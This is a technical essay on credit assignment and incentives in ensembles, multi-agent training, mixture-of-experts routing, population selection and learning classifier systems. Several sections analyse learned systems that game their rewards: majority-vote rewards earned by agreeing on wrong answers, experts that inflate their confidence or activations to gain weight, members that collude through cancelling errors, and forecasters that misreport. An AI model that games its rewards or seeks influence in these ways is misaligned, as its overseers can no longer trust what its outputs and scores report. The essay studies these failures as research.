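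Better credit assignment can't create a signal when an agent's choice of message barely affects the result. Chen and colleagues split the repeated results for each message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first agent's message, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise was roughly twice as high in the longer chain, but the variance in the messages' true values had fallen from 0.077 to 0.003, so the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference.

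A plain shared reward sometimes works best. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained four agents with separate weights to describe chest X-rays. Three covered the left, right and centre of the image, and the fourth combined their findings into a report. One of the three clinical measures was CheXbert F1, which measures whether a report identifies the same conditions as the radiologist's.

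| Training | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 0.523 |
| Team, untrained | 0.309 |
| Single agent, trained | 0.502 |
| Team, difference rewards | 0.518 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.556 |

Baba and colleagues suggest that the difference rewards also measured how well the fourth agent handled a missing section, which never happens in normal use. By the argument above, that alone shouldn't bias the average gradient, but writing a second report for each comparison adds randomness. The shared reward didn't make the regional agents lazy. The left agent's draft described the left side about as accurately as the final report did and contained almost nothing correct about the right, and the right agent's draft followed the same pattern for its side. Giving the agents clearly separate jobs may have helped, since no agent could leave its region to another.

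### When the group's reward is the wrong one

A shared reward removes conflict within the group, but the reward can still differ from what the designers want. Suppose no correct answers are available and three members each get a reward of 1 whenever they all agree. They can get the full reward by always answering "yes", which makes the group's answers useless even though no member exploits another.

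*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measures a milder version of this. One language model answered each mathematics problem several times and earned a reward for each answer that matched the majority. The average reward exceeded the model's accuracy by 0.09 at first and by 0.15 later in training, as the votes became more concentrated. In a comparison run trained on the correct answers, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Accuracy on the training problems was nearly identical in the two runs for the first 15 steps, so the extra reward came from agreement on wrong answers.

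The radiology team has a similar weakness, because its reward is based on overlap with existing reports and on the conditions that automatic tools detect. Baba and colleagues warn that clinicians may not find higher-scoring reports better. Six physicians compared the team's reports with the originals for ten X-rays, without knowing which was which, and their votes split almost evenly.

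## When the weights of the members are learned

Most of the aggregators so far have had fixed weights, but a mixture of experts learns them. Its members are called experts, and an extra network, the gate, computes a weight for each expert from the input. An expert can therefore dominate on some inputs and count for almost nothing on others. This means a member could move the aggregate by obtaining more weight as well as by changing its output.

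### Two losses for one mixture

The gate usually computes a score xᵢ for each expert and applies softmax to turn the scores into weights:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The aggregate is the weighted mean, f̄ = Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, compared two ways to train the experts and the gate together:

- joint loss: (f̄ − y)²
- separate losses: Σᵢ pᵢ(fᵢ − y)²

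The joint loss measures the error of the blended output, so each expert has to cancel whatever error the others leave. Jacobs and colleagues objected that a change in one expert then changes what all the others should output, and that training tends to use many experts for every case. For the separate losses, they imagined the gate picking one expert at random, choosing expert i with probability pᵢ. The loss is the expected squared error of the chosen expert, so each expert has to produce the whole answer.

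The slopes with respect to expert i's output are 2pᵢ(f̄ − y) for the joint loss and 2pᵢ(fᵢ − y) for the separate losses. These are weighted versions of the slopes in joint and independent training. With separate losses, the other experts can still affect how strongly an expert trains, because the gate may change that expert's weight, but they can't reverse the direction in which its output is trained.

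### What each loss teaches the gate

Raising expert i's score xᵢ raises its weight pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other weight pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Any weighted average Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ therefore changes at the rate pᵢ × (aᵢ − the average). Both gate gradients follow from this rule.

For the joint loss, the quantity averaged is the output. The blend moves at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), and the chain rule gives

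2(f̄ − y) × pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

For the separate losses, the quantity averaged is the squared error. Writing L for the weighted average of these errors, the slope is

pᵢ[(fᵢ − y)² − L]

The joint loss raises an expert's score if moving the blend towards that expert's output would bring the blend closer to the target, whereas the separate losses raise the score if the expert's own error is below average.

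These can point in opposite directions. Suppose the correct answer is 6 and two experts output 5 and 10, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The blend is 5.5, so the joint loss is 0.25. The weighted average of the separate losses is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5. A negative slope in the table means training raises the quantity.

| | Expert at 5 | Expert at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for the score, joint loss | 0.45 | −0.45 |
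| Slope for the score, separate losses | −1.35 | 1.35 |
| Slope for the output, joint loss | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Slope for the output, separate losses | −1.8 | 0.8 |

The blend is too low, so the joint loss raises it by giving more weight to the expert at 10. If the outputs stay fixed, the weights settle at 0.8 and 0.2, where the blend is exactly 6. The separate losses instead reduce that expert's weight, because its squared error is 16 times the other's, and the weights move towards 1 and 0.

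The joint loss also pushes the output of 10 further up. In *Lecture 15*, a set of slides for a neural networks course, Hinton uses a picture of this situation to explain why averaging is bad, and asks whether we really want to move a predictor away from the target.

The gap between the two losses, 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25, is the weighted spread of the outputs around the blend, as in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. Training with separate losses tends to assign each case to a single expert because these losses penalise spread, which the gate can reduce by concentrating the weight on one expert.

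In their experiments, Jacobs and colleagues used a third loss, which worked better. It treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve and scales the expert's slope by its responsibility instead of its weight. If two equally weighted experts are 2 and 3 away from the target, separate losses give slopes of 2 and 3, so the worse expert learns faster. The third loss gives slopes of about 1.85 and 0.23, so the better expert learns faster, which speeds up specialisation.

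"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tests its method on four vowels spoken by 75 people. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data to reach a set error, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In every simulation, the gate ended up giving almost all the weight to two or three experts. The experiment compared mixtures with single networks, so it isn't evidence about the joint loss.

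Designers sometimes want one expert to cancel another's error. In *Nested Mixture of Experts*, Ahn and Sentis (2020) predicted the motion of simulated robots, including a hopping robot whose foot can touch the ground with its toe, its heel, both or neither. They used separate losses across these four cases because different equations apply in each. Within each case, they combined a physics model and a neural network under a joint loss, so that the network would learn to correct for what the physics model left out.

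### Whether an expert learns to seek weight

In the classic design, the gate computes the weights from the input alone. An expert's parameters have no effect on its weight for the current example, so its gradient treats that weight as a constant. If an expert does well on some kind of input, the gate will later give it more weight on inputs of that kind, but the gradient doesn't include this delayed effect, so any incentive to gain weight stays hidden, in the terms of Krueger and colleagues.

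Large language models stack many layers of experts, and each layer's output becomes part of the input to later gates. The gradient can therefore train an expert to influence how later gates choose among their own experts, but not to raise its own weight, which the gate for its layer has already set.

Some gates do take the experts' outputs as input. *MoE-SPNet* (Fu, Gong and colleagues, 2018) labels every pixel of a photograph using four experts, each covering a different width of surroundings. Its gate sets the weights from the experts' predictions, so changing a prediction also changes the weights. An expert influences its weight more directly if it produces its own score, such as a confidence or the size of its internal activations. The gate gradients above then apply to the expert's own parameters, and the behaviour they reinforce depends on the loss.

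With a shared joint loss, an expert learns to report a high score wherever giving it more weight would help the group. In the example, the expert at 10 learns to report more confidence until its weight reaches 0.2, although its answer is off by 4. Its confidence now measures how useful its error is to the group. The expert exaggerates its confidence, but this doesn't make any other member worse off. With shared separate losses, the expert at 10 would learn to report less confidence.

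Now suppose each expert has its own target tᵢ for the blend. The slope of its loss with respect to its score is

2(f̄ − tᵢ) × pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

If the expert outputs its own target, this becomes −2pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)², which is never positive, so training raises the expert's score on every input where its output differs from the blend, whether or not that output is correct.

Suppose the experts at 5 and 10 have those numbers as their targets and can change only their scores. The slopes are −0.45 and −4.05, so the score of the expert at 10 rises nine times as fast at first. Once the weights are equal, both scores keep rising at the same rate and the blend stays at 7.5. If the correct answer is still 6, the blend's error has grown from 0.5 to 1.5. The learned weights now produce a plain mean, and the scores no longer indicate which expert to trust.

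A designer can prevent this by training the scores on something other than the aggregate's loss. For example, each expert could learn to predict its own error, while the system blocks the aggregate's gradient from reaching that prediction. Training would then correct an inflated score as a prediction error, as it does for subagents that only predict their returns.

### Why some experts fall behind

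Even without weight-seeking, the weights can become very unequal. Under both losses, an expert's slope has its weight as a factor, so an expert with more weight learns faster.

Suppose two experts both output 4, the target is 6, and the weights happen to be 0.6 and 0.4. After a gradient step of size 0.1, the outputs are 4.24 and 4.16. The first expert is now slightly better, so the gate raises its weight. The higher weight makes it learn faster still, so a small accidental lead can grow.

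Modern language models strengthen the effect by running only a few experts for each token. In a layer with perhaps 64 experts, the gate, or router, scores all of them and sends the token to the top few. The layer sums their weighted outputs. One loss at the end of the model trains everything, so this is a form of joint training.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that under this loss an expert not selected for a token receives no gradient from that token, and neither does the part of the router that scores that expert. Without intervention, the router sends tokens to fewer and fewer experts.

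The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which developers add to the main one:

N × Σᵢ FᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, Fᵢ is the share of assignments that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is its average weight before the router discards the low scorers. If two experts have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and average weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 2 × (0.72 + 0.02) = 1.48. With equal shares and weights it is 1. The shares are counts, which have no useful gradient, so the gradient of the loss comes through the average weights. It lowers the scores of busy experts on all tokens, including the ones they handle best.

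An alternative method leaves the gradient unchanged and instead adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts. It raises the bias a little if the expert has received too few tokens and lowers it if the expert has received too many. Ahrac and colleagues compared the two methods in billion-parameter models where the router picks six of 64 experts. They also tried replacing the learned router with a running average of the tokens each expert had received, so that a new token goes to the experts whose past tokens it most resembles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

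| Routing | Busiest expert's load above average | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with balancing loss | 52.6% | 20.54 |
| Learned, with biases | 8.4% | 20.40 |
| Running averages, with biases | 3.7% | 21.01 |

The router stores a list of numbers for each expert, and the balancing loss also made these lists more similar to each other. Their average similarity was about 0.6 with the balancing loss and between 0.13 and 0.32 with biases, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Each setting ran once, and the run with the balancing loss also had a penalty on large scores, so the balancing loss may not account for the whole difference.

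Balancing would only partly restrain experts with their own objectives, because it limits how much an expert is used overall but not on which inputs. An expert could report low scores on inputs that matter little to its objective and high scores on those that matter a lot, much as Ecoffet and Lehman's voting networks saved their votes for the trolley problem that mattered more.

### Experts that set their own weights

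A router has to predict which expert suits a token without running the experts. Several recent designs instead select experts by their own activations, on the theory that an expert responds more strongly to inputs it can handle.

Models with ordinary routers provide some evidence for this. Ahrac and colleagues found that an expert's activations were larger for tokens to which the router had given it a higher score. They attribute this to training, which adjusts an expert and its part of the router along the same direction for each token they share. In *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) removed the routers from two trained models and instead selected the experts with the largest activations. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mixtral scored 66.7% with the best version of this method, down from 70.4% with its router, while Phi-3.5 fell from 78.2% to 38.0%. Activation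 size can replace a router in some models, but developers can't rely on it unless they train for it.

*CompeteSMoE* (Pham, Do and colleagues, 2024) rewards larger outputs in training by using the size of each expert's output as its score. This requires running every expert on every token, so the method does it on only about 5% of training steps in each layer, and uses those steps to teach an ordinary router to predict which experts will score highest. On the remaining steps, the router sets the weights from the input alone, which leaves little or no gradient towards larger outputs.

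In models with 36 million parameters, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 34.1 to 31.3 in one architecture and from 34.7 to 34.2 in another. These were single runs without a balancing loss. *CompeteSMoE* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is an improved version of the same work. It proves that competition needs fewer examples than softmax routing and extends the tests to models that follow instructions about images.

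Autonomy-of-Experts removes the router. Each expert first compresses the token into a low-dimensional vector. The experts whose vectors have the largest norms finish the computation, and a softmax turns those norms into weights. The gradient of the main loss therefore reaches each expert through its weight as well as its output, and can train it to produce larger norms for some tokens than for others.

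Lv and colleagues trained models with 732 million parameters, in which two of eight experts handle each token. The accuracies below are averages over eight tasks, for lists of 256 numbers.

| | Without balancing loss | With balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 43.28% | 43.68% |
| Experts select themselves | 44.12% | 44.46% |

Models this small scored barely above guessing on several of these tasks, so gains of less than a point are weak evidence. The lower training loss of the self-selecting models is more convincing. These models also spread tokens more evenly than the router did in 11 of 12 layers when neither had a balancing loss.

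The extra time and memory needed for training grow with the number of experts, because each one has to begin processing every token. With eight experts, training ran at 93% of the usual speed and used 13% more memory. In a later comparison with 64 experts, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* that training took 1.6 times as many hours and 1.3 times as much memory. With 256 experts, training required too many resources to be practical.

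In *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), each expert switches itself on when its activation exceeds a learned threshold, with no softmax and no limit on how many experts can be active. The weights don't have to sum to one, so a higher activation for one expert doesn't automatically reduce another's weight.

*Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) uses part of the token's internal representation directly as the experts' scores. Its models performed about as well as those with a learned router. Without a balancing loss, their routing entropy, which measures how evenly the experts are used, was about 17% higher. Earlier layers produce this representation, so the experts in those layers in effect help set the weights of experts in later layers.

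### Checking for inflated activations

If activation size determines weight, an expert could increase its weight by responding strongly to every input. The Autonomy-of-Experts study looked for such "egoistic" experts by tracking each one's average activation during training. Except early in training, experts in the same layer had similar averages. In the run without a balancing loss, some experts in the middle and upper layers started with much weaker activations than the rest, but they caught up on their own. The balancing loss closed the gap sooner because, in this design, it trains the experts directly and makes underused ones respond more strongly.

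This check can detect an expert that is too strong everywhere, but it would miss two other kinds of inflation. If all the activations grew by the same amount, the weights would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and the growth would not affect the loss. An expert could also be too strong on some tokens and too weak on others and still have an ordinary average. But all these experts share one loss, so training favours a strong response only where it helps the model.

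The coupling study by Lv and colleagues is a more direct test because it adds a loss that inflated numbers might satisfy. The design keeps the router but aims to make it reflect what the experts can do. The router's list of numbers for expert i serves as a stand-in for the tokens that expert receives. Let M[i, j] be the strength of expert j's response to the stand-in for expert i. In the default setting, the loss penalises expert i whenever another expert j responds more strongly to i's stand-in than i does (M[i, j] exceeds M[i, i]), or i responds more strongly to j's stand-in than to its own (M[j, i] exceeds M[i, i]).

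In an ordinary model, this condition failed in every layer. In the worst layer, at least one response was more than four times as strong as the one it should have stayed below. This is consistent with the finding of Ahrac and colleagues, who compared each expert's responses with that expert's own average. An expert can respond most strongly to the tokens the router sends it even if another expert responds more strongly to those same tokens.

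The new loss fell to 0.00 in all 12 layers. Larger numbers in the experts could in principle have caused part of this drop, but the average sizes of the router's lists and the experts' weights were both slightly smaller than in the ordinary model. In models with 15 billion parameters, the loss raised MMLU accuracy from 63.5% to 64.6% and slowed training by less than 1%.

Inflation fails here because the loss sums every expert's penalties. Suppose two experts each respond with strength 0.5 to their own stand-in and 0.8 to the other's. Each has a penalty of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, for a total of 1.2. If the first expert doubles both its own weights and its list in the router, its response to its own stand-in becomes 2, and both cross-responses become 1.6. Its penalty drops to zero, but the second expert's rises to 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2. The total therefore rises from 1.2 to 2.2, so the shared loss discourages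 the change. If each expert trained only on its own penalty, the gradient would favor inflation in the first expert, and could then favor it in the second.

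## Selecting members by their effect on the outcome

A gate adjusts its weights by gradient, but developers also choose members more crudely, by training more candidates than they need, scoring them and keeping the best. Some procedures repeat this many times, replacing low scorers with copies of high scorers and then training all of them further.

A gradient covers only the effects that the training procedure differentiates. Selection uses nothing but the score, so it keeps whatever went with a high score, including effects that the members' own gradients leave out. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, expresses this as a formula. If learner i has output zᵢ and leaves cᵢ copies, one round of copying changes the average output by

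Cov(c, z) / (average number of copies)

The covariance is positive if learners with higher outputs tend to leave more copies. Suppose four learners output 6, 6, 6 and 8, and a copy of the learner that output 8 replaces one that output 6. The average rises from 6.5 to 7. The formula gives the same result whether the copied learner scored well because it was accurate, because it was lucky, or because it moved the aggregate.

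Members that train separately can still be selected for their effect on the aggregate. Suppose four members output 5, 5, 5 and 9 when the correct answer is 6. The mean is exactly right, and without the 9 it would drop to 5. Training on its own loss moves the fourth member's output down towards 6, but a developer who selects members by the group's result will keep the member that outputs 9.

Selection acts only on differences that already exist between members, so pruning a finished ensemble once doesn't make any member more extreme. Repeated rounds of selection, copying and random change can push outputs further each time, unless the members' own gradients pull them back faster.

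### Accuracy, contribution and influence

A member's stand-alone accuracy depends only on its own loss. Its contribution, or leave-one-out score, is its difference reward, which is how much the aggregate's loss rises when the member is removed. Its raw influence is how far the aggregate moves when the member is removed, whether or not the move helps. The table compares these scores in two ensembles that average their members' outputs, where the correct answer is 6.

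| Outputs | Member | Own squared error | Contribution | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 2, 10 | Either 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 2, 10 | The 2 or the 10 | 16 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 6, 6, 6, 10 | Any 6 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 6, 6, 6, 10 | The 10 | 16 | −1 | 1 |

In the first ensemble, the mean is 6, and removing either 6 doesn't change it. Removing the 2 raises the mean to 7.33, and removing the 10 lowers it to 4.67. Either removal adds about 1.8 to the squared error, so leave-one-out scoring ranks the two inaccurate members highest, although each is useful only for cancelling the other's error. In the second ensemble, the 10 has the most influence and makes the aggregate worse.

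The reversal in the first ensemble is exact whenever the mean is right. The members' errors then add up to zero, so if a member with error d leaves, the errors of the others add up to −d. Their mean is off by d/(M − 1), and the departed member's contribution is

d² / (M − 1)²

This contribution equals the member's own squared error divided by a constant, so ranking members by contribution reverses their ranking by accuracy. Leave-one-out selection therefore favors members with the cancelling offsets that Jeffares and colleagues call learner collusion, whereas joint training only allows such offsets.

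If an outer procedure replaced the two lowest contributors with copies of the two highest, one round would turn 6, 6, 2 and 10 into 2, 2, 10 and 10. The mean would still be 6, but the average member loss would double from 8 to 16, and removing any one member would now raise the ensemble's loss by 1.78.

Learned weights can drift the same way. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) multiplies each member's weight by exp(η × contribution) after every outcome, where η sets the speed, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. With squared error and η = 0.5, one update to the first ensemble raises the weights of the 2 and the 10 from 0.25 to 0.35 each. Removing either would now add 4.8 to the loss instead of 1.78, so the next update favours them more strongly, and the weight of the two 6s shrinks towards zero.

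Wang also argues that rewarding members for their contribution makes honest reporting the best strategy whatever the others report. This isn't true when the aggregate is a plain mean scored by squared error, because a member then contributes most by offsetting the others' errors.

The 2 and the 10 score well because their errors cancel reliably. If the members' errors are instead independent and average zero, a noisy member usually adds more error than it removes, and the noisiest member has the lowest average contribution. Leave-one-out scoring is then a reasonable guide to accuracy. It misleads most when members have lasting offsets, and validation data won't reveal those offsets if they cancel there too.

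### Pruning and Shapley values

Suppose a developer prunes the first ensemble to two members by repeatedly removing the lowest contributor. The developer removes one of the 6s first, then the other, because it still contributes nothing next to the 2 and the 10. Pruning by stand-alone accuracy would have left the two 6s instead. Both pairs have a mean of 6, but the 2 and the 10 depend on their errors continuing to cancel.

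The Shapley value, which also counts contributions to smaller groups, reverses this ranking. With squared error, each 6 has a Shapley value about 4.7 higher than the 2 or the 10. Most of the gap comes from each member's loss on its own, which is 0 for a 6 and 16 for the 2. The 2 contributes more than a 6 only when it joins a group that already contains the 10.

Neither score treats duplicates well. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with training examples instead of ensemble members. In a small dataset made of clusters, removing one point from a cluster of several left the classifier's boundary unchanged, so those points had a leave-one-out score of zero. Only a point with no neighbours scored above zero. Deleting all the zero-scoring points would remove every cluster except that lone point. Shapley values were lower for points in larger clusters, and the lone point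 again scored highest. Accurate ensemble members are prone to the same problem, because members close to the correct answer are also close to each other.

*The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) applies Shapley values to yes-or-no classifiers. Each member adds the probability it gives to the correct label, divided by the number of members in the full ensemble, and a group succeeds if the total reaches a threshold. In this game, adding a member can never hurt a group, and two errors can't cancel as the 2 and the 10 do.

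They tested the method on a random forest of 50 trees, adding trees to a smaller ensemble in order of their estimated Shapley values. On two of three datasets, the resulting ensembles beat those built by other selection methods. They also mixed random noise into the predictions of ten trees in a forest of 20, and the estimated Shapley values of those ten dropped considerably even when the noise was slight.

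Rozemberczki and Sarkar also calculate a second score for each member's share in the ensemble's wrong decisions. In an ensemble of 1,000 small neural networks with 8 to 128 hidden units, the larger networks scored higher on both measures, so they had more influence but were not necessarily more useful. One possible reason is that larger networks give more extreme probabilities. If two members always favour the same label, one with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.95, the more confident member gets more credit when they are right and more blame when they are wrong. A developer who selected members only on the first score would favour overconfidence.

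### Solo strength in teams of language models

*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a language model's solo score predicts its contribution to a team. The study used five pools of three to eight models, twelve datasets and twelve methods of combining models, grouped into routing, discussion and joint training. It found no significant correlation in 12 of the 15 combinations of pool and method group, and correlations of at most 0.29 in the other three.

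However, each correlation pools datasets of very different difficulty. On an easy dataset, every model scores well alone and contributes little to the team, so pooling could hide a tendency for stronger models to contribute more within each dataset. Feng and colleagues also use leave-one-out scores in place of Shapley values because they take less computation. They report that the two measures correlate in their data, but the ensemble of 6, 6, 2 and 10 shows that they can give opposite rankings.

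A training experiment gives firmer evidence that a stronger model does not always contribute more to its team. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model to work with three larger models that stayed fixed, testing three methods of combining answers on eight tasks. Training on the model's own correctness usually helped the team too, but one run on a multilingual exam raised the model's solo accuracy by 6.2 percentage points and lowered the team's by 3.6. Training on the team's result improved the team in all 24 combinations of task and method. The average gain for each method was between 4.0 and 5.4 points.

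The difference was larger on olympiad problems that the model hadn't trained on. Two versions trained to answer correctly on their own lowered the team's score by 20 and 25 points, while the version trained on the team's result raised it by 7.5.

Feng and colleagues set out to reward the model for its contribution to the team's result, but they could train it on the team's result alone. Their reward subtracts a term that is the same for every attempt at a question, so the term cancels completely. As with other difference rewards, the subtraction doesn't change the model's incentive.

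When a developer uses contribution scores to choose among members of the toy ensemble, the group result cancels because all four members share it. Their ranking depends entirely on how badly the group does without each of them. A contribution score that gives the same gradient as the group's own result can therefore reward members for being hard to remove when used for selection.

### Selection that reveals a hidden incentive

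Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides. They built two tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In both, the learner can give up some performance now to make the next step easier, but the researchers wanted it to ignore this option.

In the prediction task, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so its best prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes one of the next two numbers perfectly predictable.

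In the second task, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers trained the agents on their immediate reward alone, which should teach them to defect.

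Plain gradient learners almost never took the long-term option in either task. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of a set number of steps, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its performance on the last step of the interval.

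The incentive had little visible effect with 10 learners, but populations of 100 or 1,000 often took the long-term option, especially when copying happened at short intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to give up present performance and then scores unusually well. Shorter intervals allow more rounds of copying.

One reason cooperation spread is that the score on the last step depends on earlier moves, and the learner's own update doesn't account for the later effects of those moves. But cooperation also spread when copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then relies on a correlation between successive moves, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier and is benefiting from it.

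In their example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and a copy of it replaces another agent. At the next step, the first defector earns −0.5, while the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated. By the third step, both defectors earn −0.5 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so copies of cooperators begin to replace the defectors.

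A control experiment separated these explanations by replacing copying in the outer loop with a policy gradient on the total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but it can't explain the result with copying after every step.

Q-learning sometimes failed the second test without any outer loop. This learner averaged the rewards it had received for each action, and it usually repeated its last action. Most of its experience of each action therefore came after taking that same action, which made cooperation look better than it was at any single step. When the researchers set the previous move to "cooperate" and gave the learner one invented memory of earning −0.5 by defecting, it kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without those starting conditions, it always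 learned to defect.

To hide the incentive again, the researchers tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the task, so a learner that cooperates benefits whichever learner arrives next. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level of plain gradient learners, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated in up to 20% of moves.

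Context swapping failed in a simulated news service where each article made its readers more interested in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. With 20 recommenders and copying every ten steps, accuracy improved faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and swapping had no clear effect on it. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this task because the parallel audiences diverge, so the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another.

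### From future data to an aggregate

The learners in these tests don't form an ensemble, since each one influences its own future data and no aggregator combines their outputs. The finding that carries over is that copying by score can reveal an incentive that every learner's own update hides. In an ensemble, this would require a score that depends on the member's output through the aggregate. If a developer scores each member alone on fixed data, selection favours the 6s over the 2 and the 10, as the members' own gradients do.

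Selection for a fixed number of places also puts members in competition, whereas under one shared loss no member gains from another's failure. Each member that stays takes a place another could have had. Keeping the 2 and the 10, for example, removes the two accurate members, even if the aggregate is no worse for it.

The counterpart of context swapping here is to score members in many randomly drawn groups. If the partners' errors average zero and don't depend on the member being scored, a member with error d adds d²/M² to the expected squared error of a group of M. Random partners therefore leave a member at 2 with a penalty, whereas a fixed partner at 10 offsets its error. The penalty is weak, because an error of 4 adds only 1 in groups of four, compared with 16 when the member is scored alone. There may be no published test of this idea, or of population-based training on members that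 share an aggregate.

### Forecasters who compete for weight

Past scores can also determine how much weight each member gets. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of the website FiveThirtyEight, which averaged opinion polls and weighted pollsters partly by their record. In a standard method, the aggregator multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss after every event, where η again sets the speed of the change. An expert who wants more weight may gain by misreporting under this rule.

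If the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an expert maximises its expected weight by reporting 0 or 1. An expert who believes that an event has a 49% chance does best by reporting 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen and reports 1, the two reports are tied, although the honest forecasts clearly favour the event. Squared error removes this incentive because an honest forecast minimises the expected loss.

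But an expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that competition for shares rewards misreporting even under squared error. Suppose one of three equally weighted experts believes an event has a 50% chance, and the other two report 0. If the event happens, the other two lose much of their weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps gives it a larger share. With η = 0.5, its best report is about 0.53, which raises its expected share only from 38.55% to 38.57%.

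Freeman and colleagues fix this by multiplying each share by 1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss). The shares still add up to one, and each expert's next share falls linearly with its own loss, so honest reporting is again the best strategy. This guarantee covers experts who care only about the next round. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends it to experts who plan further ahead, provided that they regard the rounds as independent. Its method assigns penalty points at random, with a higher probability for a higher loss, and follows the expert with the fewest points.

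These experts choose their reports deliberately. A network trained only on its own squared error has no incentive to manipulate the aggregate, but an outer procedure that copied the members with the most weight could introduce one.

### Rules that spread because they are strong

Learning classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, select among rules of the form "if the situation matches this pattern, take this action". Matching rules compete to choose the action, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from successful ones. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes John Holland's standard design of 1980, which gave each rule a single number, its strength, that measured the reward it had earned. Strength determined both which rules acted and which ones bred.

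Using one number for both purposes helps over-general rules, which match too many situations and are right in only some of them. Suppose two situations are equally common. Going left earns 1,000 in the first and nothing in the second, and going right earns 100 in the second. If a rule's strength is the average reward the system gets when it takes that rule's action, a rule that always goes left has a strength of 500, while an accurate rule for the second situation has 100. The over-general rule therefore wins in the second situation and earns nothing. The genetic algorithm also copies it more often, and the accurate rule is a likely candidate for deletion.

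This happens because the rewards are unequal. If the correct action earned 100 in both situations, the over-general rule would have a strength of 50 and lose to the accurate one. In *Strength or Accuracy?*, Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues (2000) trace strong over-general rules to unequal rewards, and point out that any non-trivial task with several steps has such rewards. In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs (2004) calls these rules the Achilles' heel of strength-based systems.

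Holland's first system, from 1978, had sharply penalised rules that predicted too much reward. Bull considers the later shift to strength perhaps the most significant change between the two designs. Stewart Wilson returned to accuracy in 1995 with XCS, described in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*. Each rule in XCS predicts its reward, and selection favours rules whose predictions are accurate, however small the reward. In the example, the accurate rule survives because its prediction of 100 is always right, while the over-general rule predicts 500 and is always wrong by 500.

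XCS thus separates a rule's chance of surviving from its influence on the action, much as prediction training does for subagents that report values to an arbitrator. But Kovacs shows that over-general rules can also thrive in XCS if rewards vary more in some situations than in others. A correct rule whose reward is very noisy can look less accurate than an over-general rule. Bull reports that a strength-based system has outperformed XCS on some noisy tasks.
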